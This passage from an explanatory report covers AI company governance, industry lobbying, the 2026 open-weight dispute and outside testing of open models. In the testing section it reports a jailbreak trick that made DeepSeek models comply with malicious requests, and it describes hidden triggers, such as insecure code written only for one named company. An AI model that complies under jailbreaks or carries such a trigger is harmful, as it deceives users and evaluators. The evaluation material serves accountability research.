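The director would therefore have to persuade three colleagues to reach a majority of a full board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that refers such a decision to the board. The board could still take up the question, since directors supervise the chief executive, but only if they learned of the problem in time.

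If the trust's four directors agreed, they could stop the release without anybody else's vote. However, the trust does not always have four directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, when one of the trust's seats had been vacant since a resignation in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, one of the shareholders' three, had the casting vote under the charter then in force and would have won if the vote had split between the two groups.

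If the board refused to act, the director could appeal to the trustees. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the prospectus that the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustees therefore could not order a delay, but they could replace their four directors with people who would vote for one. This is a powerful threat, but the trustees could hardly find and appoint four suitable people by Monday. According to Sharma, one of the four seats has additional approval requirements, so the trust might control only three of the board's seven seats outright.

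OpenAI's committee can intervene faster, but Anthropic's trustees, who hold no shares in the company, probably have less reason to hesitate before using their powers. A trust that could also suspend a release for, say, 30 days while it consulted its directors would have both advantages, though it would need enough staff to recognise a dangerous release.

Much depends on who the trustees are. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees elect their own successors and serve one-year terms, so the membership can change quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced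 in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, but by October he was no longer a trustee. Frazier called the reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character and noted that the founders helped select the first trustees.

Anthropic could afford the delay on Mowshowitz's figures, which put its cash at $131 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Losing $2 billion would use up about 1.5% of the cash, and Anthropic would still be selling its older models. But repeated pauses could threaten the company, since it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power and needs fast growth to pay for it. Sharma recommends that a company calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before it approves any launch, because a right to pause is of little use to a board if the company cannot afford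 to pause.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders cannot use their 50.1% of general votes to remove the trust's four directors, because only the trust elects those directors. But whoever can change or abolish the trust has the final say over the board.

Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. Fried's argument about guardians who do too much favours such a power, and he told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he expected it to make the trustees give way if investors strongly objected. The charter let the trust's special stock become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, a rule that *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* also found in an earlier version of the charter. The investors' power therefore had to come from the trust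 agreement, which was hard for outsiders to examine because Anthropic published it only when it filed to list its shares.

Mowshowitz thinks the new arrangements let the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the ordinary shareholders who buy Class A stock have much less power over the trust than Anthropic's earlier investors did. Stokel-Walker reports that changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several groups, so they are difficult either way.

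Giving employees a say in whether to end Anthropic's trust is a risk. OpenAI's staff had no vote and still forced the board to reverse its decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat and would also have a formal vote, and many of them own shares that a long delay might make less valuable. But some of them presumably joined because of the company's reputation for caution, and they might side with the trust against founders who had lost interest in caution. A vote on ending the trust would show whether employees cared more about their shares or about caution, but by then it might be too late to change the rule that gave them a vote.

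The balance will shift when the founders leave. Their special share will eventually disappear, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will also split into three groups, each serving a three-year term, so that a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at once. Until then, the founders also have influence through the committee that considers board candidates. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees, but it exempts companies under another party's control. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

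### Google DeepMind

According to the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014 on condition that an independent "ethics board" would oversee its most advanced technology. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, classes Google and Alphabet as a traditional for-profit corporation. DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but no trust or foundation has the job of holding Alphabet to it.

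In the example, Google's executives would decide whether to release the model. A director of Alphabet could ask the full board to intervene, but would need a majority. A director who lost that vote would have no other recourse inside the company. An appeal to shareholders could not succeed without the support of Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, whose special shares give them more than half the votes.

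Alphabet's board could still refuse to approve the release. Company law gives directors wide discretion, and they could reasonably conclude that an attack on hospitals would cost Alphabet more in lawsuits and lost trust than the model would earn. But a release could be profitable even after those costs if most of the harm fell on people who could not trace it to Google. Directors of an ordinary company have no duty to consider that harm for its own sake.

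The director could still resign. An American listed company has to disclose when a director leaves over a disagreement about its operations or policies, so investors and journalists would learn that something was wrong. Anthropic now has to do the same. But the company would lose the one director who objected, and the disclosure may come after the release.

### Who can go to court

The public can't enforce a company's public benefit purpose, so a director who is outvoted can't rely on members of the public to sue.

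Under Delaware's corporation law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance its purposes, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Even then they are likely to lose, because directors have met their duty if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision and did not choose something no sensible person would approve. A chief executive's report that the safeguards work, with some test results attached, might be enough for directors to count as informed.

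Suppose criminals do use the model to shut down a hospital, and a patient dies whose family owns no shares in the company. Under Delaware's public benefit provisions, the directors owed the family no duty merely because the company's conduct affected them. The family could bring an ordinary lawsuit over the death, as others have done against OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged part in self-harm and violence. They would have to show that the model contributed to the death, perhaps with records that only the company or the criminals have. If they won, they would probably receive money, which might make the company more careful, but they would gain no say over the next release.

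A campaign group with $2 million to invest could in principle buy enough Anthropic shares to sue over the balancing duty. Enforcing the terms of the trust would cost far more. Sharma explains that an outside investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and must keep it until the case ends. Before the listing, KSL reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, at which such a stake would probably cost around $100 billion. The company, the trustees and the founders' group can also enforce the trust, but they are the most likely parties to any dispute.

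The law therefore gives directors more freedom than obligation. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty by rejecting an offer as high as Elon Musk's, even if they thought him unfit to run the site. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered his fitness. But they are also free to decide how to measure the public benefit, so a board that wanted to accept could easily find public benefits in the sale.

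OpenAI is different because a charity controls it. Attorneys general can take a charity to court, so a public official can enforce the conditions of October 2025. In 2024, Tallarita thought such officials were too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. California's attorney general has since done more than Tallarita expected. He obtained the conditions, has confirmed a continuing investigation of OpenAI and is looking into the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike the public, he has the standing to demand explanations and some power to impose consequences. People can give him information and press him to act, as Aguilar and Bracy's coalition has done, but he decides whether to bring a case.

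Private lawsuits have been less successful. Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its mission failed in 2026. When Musk brought an earlier version, Tallarita noted that Musk had to guess at much of what had happened inside OpenAI, and that the promise he relied on was to develop AI for the public benefit "when applicable", which in practice let the board decide when it applied. Tallarita did not think a more detailed contract would solve the problem, because nobody can specify in advance when to dismiss a chief executive or how to weigh safety against sales. He proposed that AI companies give outsiders enforceable powers and a financial reason to use them. None of the three companies has done this on a scale that an ordinary critic could afford.

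### The companies' case for their structures

Anthropic concedes part of this criticism in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, acknowledging that the public benefit form does not make directors accountable to anyone but shareholders. It presents the trust as the remedy. The trust is meant for "key junctures", decisions whose consequences would reach far beyond the company. Anthropic prefers to rely on its founders for everyday business, and describes them in its prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their votes also protect the company from investors who might demand faster profits.

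This argument has some merit, since Anthropic's founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares, and the company has put about 5% of its stock into a fund for public benefit. But at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, each founder would still have about $4 billion of stock after the donation, which is a large financial interest. If investors cannot remove the founders, neither can anyone else who thinks they have made a serious mistake.

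OpenAI argues that its mission needs a successful business because advanced AI costs more than donors will give, and that the Foundation's stake turns the company's growth into money for charity. This is a good reason to let investors in, but a weaker reason to put mostly the same people on the boards of both the Foundation and the company, since the Foundation would own 26% whoever its directors were.

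Google has no special governance structure, but an ordinary corporate structure has advantages. Alphabet's board is clearly responsible for DeepMind, whereas at Anthropic the founders, the trust and the directors could each blame the others for a bad release. Google can also fund research from its older businesses, so it may depend less on persuading new investors that its latest model will make money.

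### Lévesque's comparison

Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, examined whether these differences affect what the companies do. Her study, which the AI Now Institute published in November 2026, describes each company's legal structure, assesses its conduct against its mission, and considers how others might enforce that mission. The companies are suitable for comparison because they profess similar aims under different legal forms. OpenAI can also be compared with its own past, because it changed from a nonprofit to a company with capped profits and then to a public benefit corporation.

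She concludes that the structures make little difference and that all three companies "move to the beat of the market", resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest. She attributes this to AI's need for enormous amounts of capital, whichever legal form a company chooses. Anthropic, for example, reported an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

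The comparison with Alphabet, which has no mission guardian, is the most informative part of Lévesque's study design. If a mission guardian strongly affected ordinary decisions, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave noticeably better than Alphabet. Lévesque finds that they do not, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on their structures. The finding also fits what happened at OpenAI in 2023.

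Her conclusion is harder to accept as a rule without exceptions. The study covers only three companies in one industry, all facing the same competition, so it cannot show how a company with a guardian would behave under less pressure. Anthropic's gift of 5% of its stock was not an obvious way to enrich its shareholders, although it may have helped the company's reputation. More importantly, Anthropic says it built the trust for rare decisions with very large consequences. A company could make every ordinary choice as Alphabet would and still withhold a catastrophic model that Alphabet would release. Too few such decisions are public to test this.

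Successful interventions would also be the hardest to see. If a director quietly persuaded a chief executive to delay a model by a month, the public would probably learn only the release date. A trust that never objected to anything would look much the same from outside. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's structure had not yet been tested and that 10 or 15 years of success might persuade other companies to copy it. Anthropic's listing has at least made the trust agreement public. OpenAI could reveal more by publishing how often its Safety and Security Committee has asked for a change or delay, and how often the company has complied.

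## How AI companies influence the rules made for them

Weak oversight inside a company would matter less if regulators set strict rules and enforced them. But AI companies also influence those rules, mostly by legal means and often openly. They shape which problems officials worry about, lobby, pay for election campaigns, fund research, and decide what outsiders learn about their models. Officials also tend to defer to people who have built something impressive.

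Wei and colleagues probably gave the first systematic account of these channels in AI policy. In early 2024 they interviewed mostly American experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, excluding anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

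| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

The counts show what the experts noticed, which may differ from what changed policy. The sample was small and not random. The interviews took place before AI investors began spending heavily on elections, so campaign money would probably rank higher now.

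### Setting the agenda

A company that influences which questions officials ask may not need to argue about the answers. Some of the experts said companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose an "arms race" with China. A legislator who comes to see the choice as one between safety and beating China has already conceded a good deal before drafting begins. Other experts said companies steered attention towards chatbots and image generators, and away from police and military uses of the same technology.

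Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of such tactics in 100 news articles. The most common were attempts to frame the debate and contentious readings of existing law. Framing may not be the most common tactic in practice, because journalists can report a public speech much more easily than a private meeting.

Companies can also influence regulation through their own safety work. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines the "if-then" promises in developers' safety policies, which commit a company to adding certain safeguards if tests find that a model has a certain dangerous ability. Companies describe these tests as rigorous enough to show when a model needs safeguards, but they also describe the science of testing as too young to support binding law. OpenAI made the second argument to the American government in 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made it in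 2024 about SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the largest developers to document and review their most advanced models. He called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Meta gives grants for research into better tests, and Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI support a fund for it. This research makes the voluntary policies look more scientific. The paper compares this to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop an uncontrolled one.

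AI companies can say without contradiction that their tests are useful but not yet mature enough to justify fines, since a test that sometimes gives false alarms can still be worth running. The argument becomes suspicious when a company never says what a mature test would look like, because it can then give the same reason for delay every year. A regulator could ask for that description and meanwhile require companies to publish their tests and results. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group, points out that large parts of the industry fought SB 1047 hard even though it covered a very narrow class of models.

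### Lobbying and campaign money

In 2023, 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington worked for industry, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. One expert told them that elected officials "kind of have to meet" lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

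Some lobbyists know the officials they lobby because they used to work in government. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a co-founder of the French developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. In the United States, Microsoft hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

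The newer AI companies have rapidly increased their spending on federal lobbying. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* report. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that by the second quarter Anthropic alone was outspending the chip maker Nvidia. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes a further spike in the third quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

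These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.4 billion, so it spent roughly $1 on federal lobbying for every $4,600 it took in. Lobbying can be worthwhile even if it rarely works. If a rule would cost a company $5 billion, a one in a thousand chance of stopping it is worth $5 million, more than Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in those six months.

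Much more money went into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on a campaign as long as they do not coordinate with the candidate. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants one national framework for AI instead of separate state laws. The industry argues that 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China (The Next Web, 2026). The network's backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It has raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks political spending by technology companies.

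A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards, according to WYSU (2026). A spokesman said the nonprofit may use Anthropic's money only to educate the public about AI policy, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website. By June, the groups favouring stricter rules had spent nearly $28 million and those favouring lighter ones $22 million, Fortune (2026) reported. The industry is therefore divided over what it wants from Congress.

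The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost in June but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". These figures come from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

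Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in the November midterms lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts $250 million from AI and cryptocurrency super PACs combined and finds that most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

The money may have had influence despite the losses in close races. A donation to a candidate who was going to win anyway may still get the donor's calls returned. Money can also work as a threat. In 2023 Andreessen and Horowitz's firm promised to support candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy", and one of the experts said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Election results don't show when a legislator drops a bill after watching Bores lose. But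 some legislators may have learned from November's results that they can survive such a campaign.

### Research, information and status

A company that funds research can support people who already agree with it, without having to change anybody's mind, as one former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues. It can also affect which questions researchers ask, because few universities have enough computing power to study the largest models without a company's help.

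Birhane and colleagues worry that AI companies sponsor the main conferences on the harms of algorithms. They presented their paper at one of these conferences, and Wei and colleagues presented theirs at another, so sponsorship evidently does not keep out critical work. The more serious loss may be the studies nobody proposes because they would need a company's data or machines.

Companies also know far more about their models than regulators do. The experts complained that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies publicise good uses of AI while saying little about their training data. Government testing may not give the public more information. Yew and Judge note that Britain's AI Security Institute often does not disclose its results, or whether the companies acted on them.

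Another fear is that companies will overwhelm regulators with more technical material than they can assess, though only one expert mentioned it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments that companies, universities, civil society groups and others sent to American federal agencies in response to 40 proposed rules or requests for information about AI. They counted the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations, which usually speak for businesses, cited laws and government documents more often than the businesses themselves did.

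This is fairly good evidence that companies are not using public comments to overwhelm officials with research. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of information, because a company may describe its own unpublished tests, which nobody else could tell the agency about, without citing anything. The study also didn't cover private meetings. Tran and colleagues found that 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for more than half of all citations to a commenter's own work, but they included universities and campaign groups as well as companies. An agency should probably check who produced a piece of evidence, whichever sector it comes from.

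The study could not measure whether the comments changed any rules. Earlier research on American agencies, which Tran and colleagues review, is mixed. Some studies find that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules. Another study, of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

Status affects whom officials believe when the evidence is unclear. According to one expert, executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside critics as out of date and present "the builders" as the people who understand AI. Another said that some politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Builders do know things that others don't, but knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on its effects on schools or hospitals. Newspapers may reinforce this deference to builders.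 Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis in which 67% of the *New York Times*'s quotations on AI came from technology companies and 6% from civil society, with insiders appearing as "experts" and critics as "sceptics".

### What would show that a rule was bent

Wei and colleagues count such influence as capture only when it produces a policy that goes against the public interest. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none at all, which is nearly the opposite of the danger Stigler described. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and one thought that legal barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, agrees that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep rivals out. It expects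 more trouble from other groups whose incomes AI threatens, such as lawyers and health care providers.

Dickinson fears that rules written for a particular technology will protect the largest companies, and would rather leave AI to general laws on fraud, injury and contract. That would prevent Congress from passing a captured AI statute, but if most of the experts are right, having no statute is one of the things companies are lobbying for. Large companies might also gain from some regulation. One expert suggested that they want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

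A rule can suit a company without being a product of capture, so proof of capture has to come from how officials made the rule. Good evidence would be a series of drafts in which a protection disappears after a company objects to it, with no independent evidence to justify the change. Comparing how officials treated other people's requests would also help. If an agency accepts poorly supported requests from large companies and refuses well-supported ones from patients or teachers, the companies' arguments probably don't fully explain its decisions.

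The AI Act's treatment of open-source software shows how hard it is to prove capture. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to leave such software out of the law, arguing that the software was critical to innovation. The final act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are used for high-risk purposes. Google got much of what it asked for, but the exemption also benefits hobbyists and university researchers, and Google's argument was reasonable. To call the exemption capture, one would have to show that lawmakers would not have adopted it without pressure from the companies, and that the public is worse off for it.

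### The dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026 American AI companies argued publicly over a possible ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, prompted the dispute. Officials in Washington were reportedly considering the ban, and according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the government was also weighing sanctions on Chinese developers.

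On 24 July, a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter argues that open weights let a small business or university use advanced AI without training a model or paying a leading developer's prices. It also argues that they increase competition and protect customers from depending on one supplier. The letter admits that weights can't be recalled once released and that modified copies are hard to trace, but argues that openness may make AI safer because more people can find and fix its faults. It also asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.

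About 270 organisations eventually signed, and many of them would profit from what they were asking for.

| What the signatory sells | Examples | How free weights could help it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | More organisations need hardware to run their own copies |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave | Customers rent machines to run the weights |
| Applications | Notion, Zendesk | The AI inside their products costs less |
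| Open-weight models | Mistral | It can keep releasing its models |
| Mainly closed models | Google, OpenAI | Little direct benefit, since free models compete with theirs |

Suppose an insurer pays a closed developer $1 million a year to sort its claims, and the developer spends $400,000 of that on cloud computing. If a free model could do the job equally well, the insurer might rent the computing itself for $600,000, because it would use it less efficiently than the developer did. The insurer would save $400,000, and the cloud company would earn $200,000 more. The developer would lose the $600,000 it had kept after paying for computing.

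The table simplifies the companies' interests. Google sells cloud computing as well as closed models. Amazon and Microsoft hold stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, so they also profit from closed models. Google and OpenAI abstained at first and signed later, and Anthropic did not sign. Some signatories, such as the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, sell no chips or cloud services.

### Anthropic's reply and distillation

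Critics, including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using them would shield American developers from competition, but said it would do little for safety because legitimate American businesses are rarely the ones likely to misuse a model. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and such a government could keep its best model secret.

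Amodei also proposed ending sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cracking down on smuggling, and acting against "industrial-scale" distillation. He further proposed mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This does not require the strong model's weights, so keeping them secret does not prevent it. Learning from finished answers also takes much less computing power than learning from raw data. Amodei argues that distillation therefore lets Chinese developers partly get around the limits on chips and come within a few months of the leading American models, though not overtake them.

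The letter defends distillation as a common and legitimate way to improve and evaluate models, but accepts that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a problem. Both sides say they want targeted legal and commercial measures, so they mostly disagree about where lawful learning ends. That boundary also affects accountability, because someone testing a closed model for bias, like someone distilling it, may need to send it thousands of questions and record the answers. A badly drafted rule against distillation could give developers a reason to block these testers.

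### What the motives prove

Each side could accuse the other of presenting its commercial interests as principles. The charge against Anthropic is strongest on distillation, because a closed developer loses sales when a rival trains a model on its answers. Limits on chips would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and cost Nvidia sales. Mandatory testing is more complicated. A $5 million test would cost Anthropic less than 0.02 per cent of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but it would cost a developer with sales of $50 million 10 per cent of them. Amodei's proposal reduces this problem by exempting less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Even so, an open developer might find the same test harder to pass, because it can't withdraw a model if it discovers a fault after release.

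His position on testing has also changed since 2024, when he thought the science was too young for prescriptive law. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic used that argument only to delay regulation. However, Anthropic already runs similar tests, which may make testing rules easier for him to support.

The letter's signatories have at least as much at stake. Their case for openness is strongest on lower prices and more choice, which customers can see for themselves. Their claim that openness makes AI safer is harder to check. For some dangers, Amodei thinks openness is at least as likely to increase the risk. Whether open models help attackers or defenders more does not depend on a chip seller's financial stake in the answer.

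Anthropic's interest in a rule does not show that the rule is bad, and Nvidia's interest in open weights does not show that they are dangerous. A locksmith who says your front door is easy to force wants to sell you a lock, but he may still be right, and you can check by trying the door. If having a motive made a claim false, both sides would be wrong, which is impossible when one simply denies what the other says.

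Motives still help in deciding what to check first. They matter more when outsiders cannot test a claim, such as a developer's statement that its unreleased model is too dangerous to publish. Statements that go against a company's interests also deserve some extra weight. The signatories had no commercial reason to admit that nobody can recall released weights, and Anthropic had little reason to point out that a ban would have protected it. Amodei's rejection of a ban was less of a sacrifice, since he was asking for other measures that would help his company.

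The two sides also share some interests that a contest between them will not reveal. Both presented the question partly as one of American leadership over foreign rivals, the kind of framing the experts had described in 2024. Neither document proposed that developers publish their training data, that the public see the results of safety tests, or that people harmed by a model have a right to an explanation. A legislator who read only these two documents might not think to ask for any of these.

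The US government had not announced a decision when Amodei replied, so there was not yet a rule that anyone could call captured, however hard both sides had lobbied. A later ban on businesses using Chinese weights would raise the question of whether closed developers had privately sought a ban that Anthropic opposed in public. If the government instead let developers release the most capable open models without testing, the question would be whether officials had better evidence of the models' safety than assurances from companies that profit from them.

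## What outsiders can check with open weights, data and code

Officials could get some of that evidence from people who download a model and test it themselves. Testers need only the weights to check claims about what a model does, but they usually need the training data and code as well to check how the developer made it. They can't settle claims about what happened inside the company from anything they download.

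| A developer's claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| "The model scores 90% on this exam" | The weights, and the settings the developer used |
| "It had not seen the exam questions in training" | The training data |
| "Filtering our training data made it safer for children" | The data, the code and enough computing power to retrain the model |
| "Our website blocks harmful replies" | Access to the website |
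| "We launched only once our safety team was satisfied" | The company's records, or testimony from its staff |

### Rerunning a developer's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government office, regularly tests Chinese models. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scored answers (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission, because DeepSeek had published the weights.

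When CAISI used a common trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI ran its own copies of the models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so this bias was in the models themselves and did not come from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

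Testers can still miss a fault by asking the wrong questions. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Someone who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

CAISI's later test of DeepSeek V4 Pro checked a developer's own account of its progress. DeepSeek's figures put the model level with American ones released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. CAISI's method resembles the one examiners use to compare students. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

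p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's model scored close to GPT-5.5 on some public benchmarks but far below it on unpublished ones. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, the scores were 44% and 78%.

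DeepSeek may have chosen to report benchmarks on which its model did well, or the model may have learned from public questions during training. Telling these explanations apart would probably require the training data, which DeepSeek has not published. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to rule out the possibility that it had run the model badly. It had also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did worst.

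PortBench is secret, which makes it harder to cheat on, but outsiders have to trust CAISI, which belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. The US Commerce Secretary announced the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates". Anyone who suspects CAISI of bias can still download the same weights and repeat the public part of its tests.

Outsiders can also test what a developer chose not to report. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model GLM-5.2, published no results on the model's hacking abilities or safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supplied both. CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but not that its ability lay between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI measured the full abilities of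 the closed American models by using versions with some safeguards switched off. The public cannot get these versions, so CAISI presumably needed the developers' help.

Testers with their own copy can find rare faults because they can run thousands of tests, which the parents who wrote to the chatbot by hand could hardly have done. Suppose the maker of the children's chatbot claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations end in harmful advice. If testers hold 3,000 typical conversations and find no harmful advice, the claim is probably true, because a model that failed 1 time in 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of no failures in 3,000 conversations (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05).

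A test result holds only for conversations like the ones the testers tried. A report by two US congressional committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. For example, a model that wrote insecure code only for one named company would pass any test that left out the name. Having the weights lets testers keep looking for such a trigger, but they may never find it.

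### The two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of its model Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, advertised a score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The experimental version ranked 2nd. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

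Several testers had already noticed that Maverick did better on LMArena than elsewhere. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons people had voted on, which showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to please voters. Meta had partly disclosed the difference by calling the version "experimental", but few readers would have guessed how much it mattered.

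The 30-place fall exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental version fell only to 5th. Even so, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that results had been "fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had fallen out with Meta's management and was leaving to start his own company, but his admission embarrassed his employer.

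Private testing gave developers another way to get a flattering score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 unreleased Meta models that had competed anonymously on LMArena before the Llama 4 launch. Its evidence was mostly the models' own answers when asked who made them, which is useful but not conclusive because models sometimes get this wrong. If a developer can enter many versions and publish only the best score, luck will inflate the result. For example, if 27 versions are equally good and each score is typically off by 10 points in either direction, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average.

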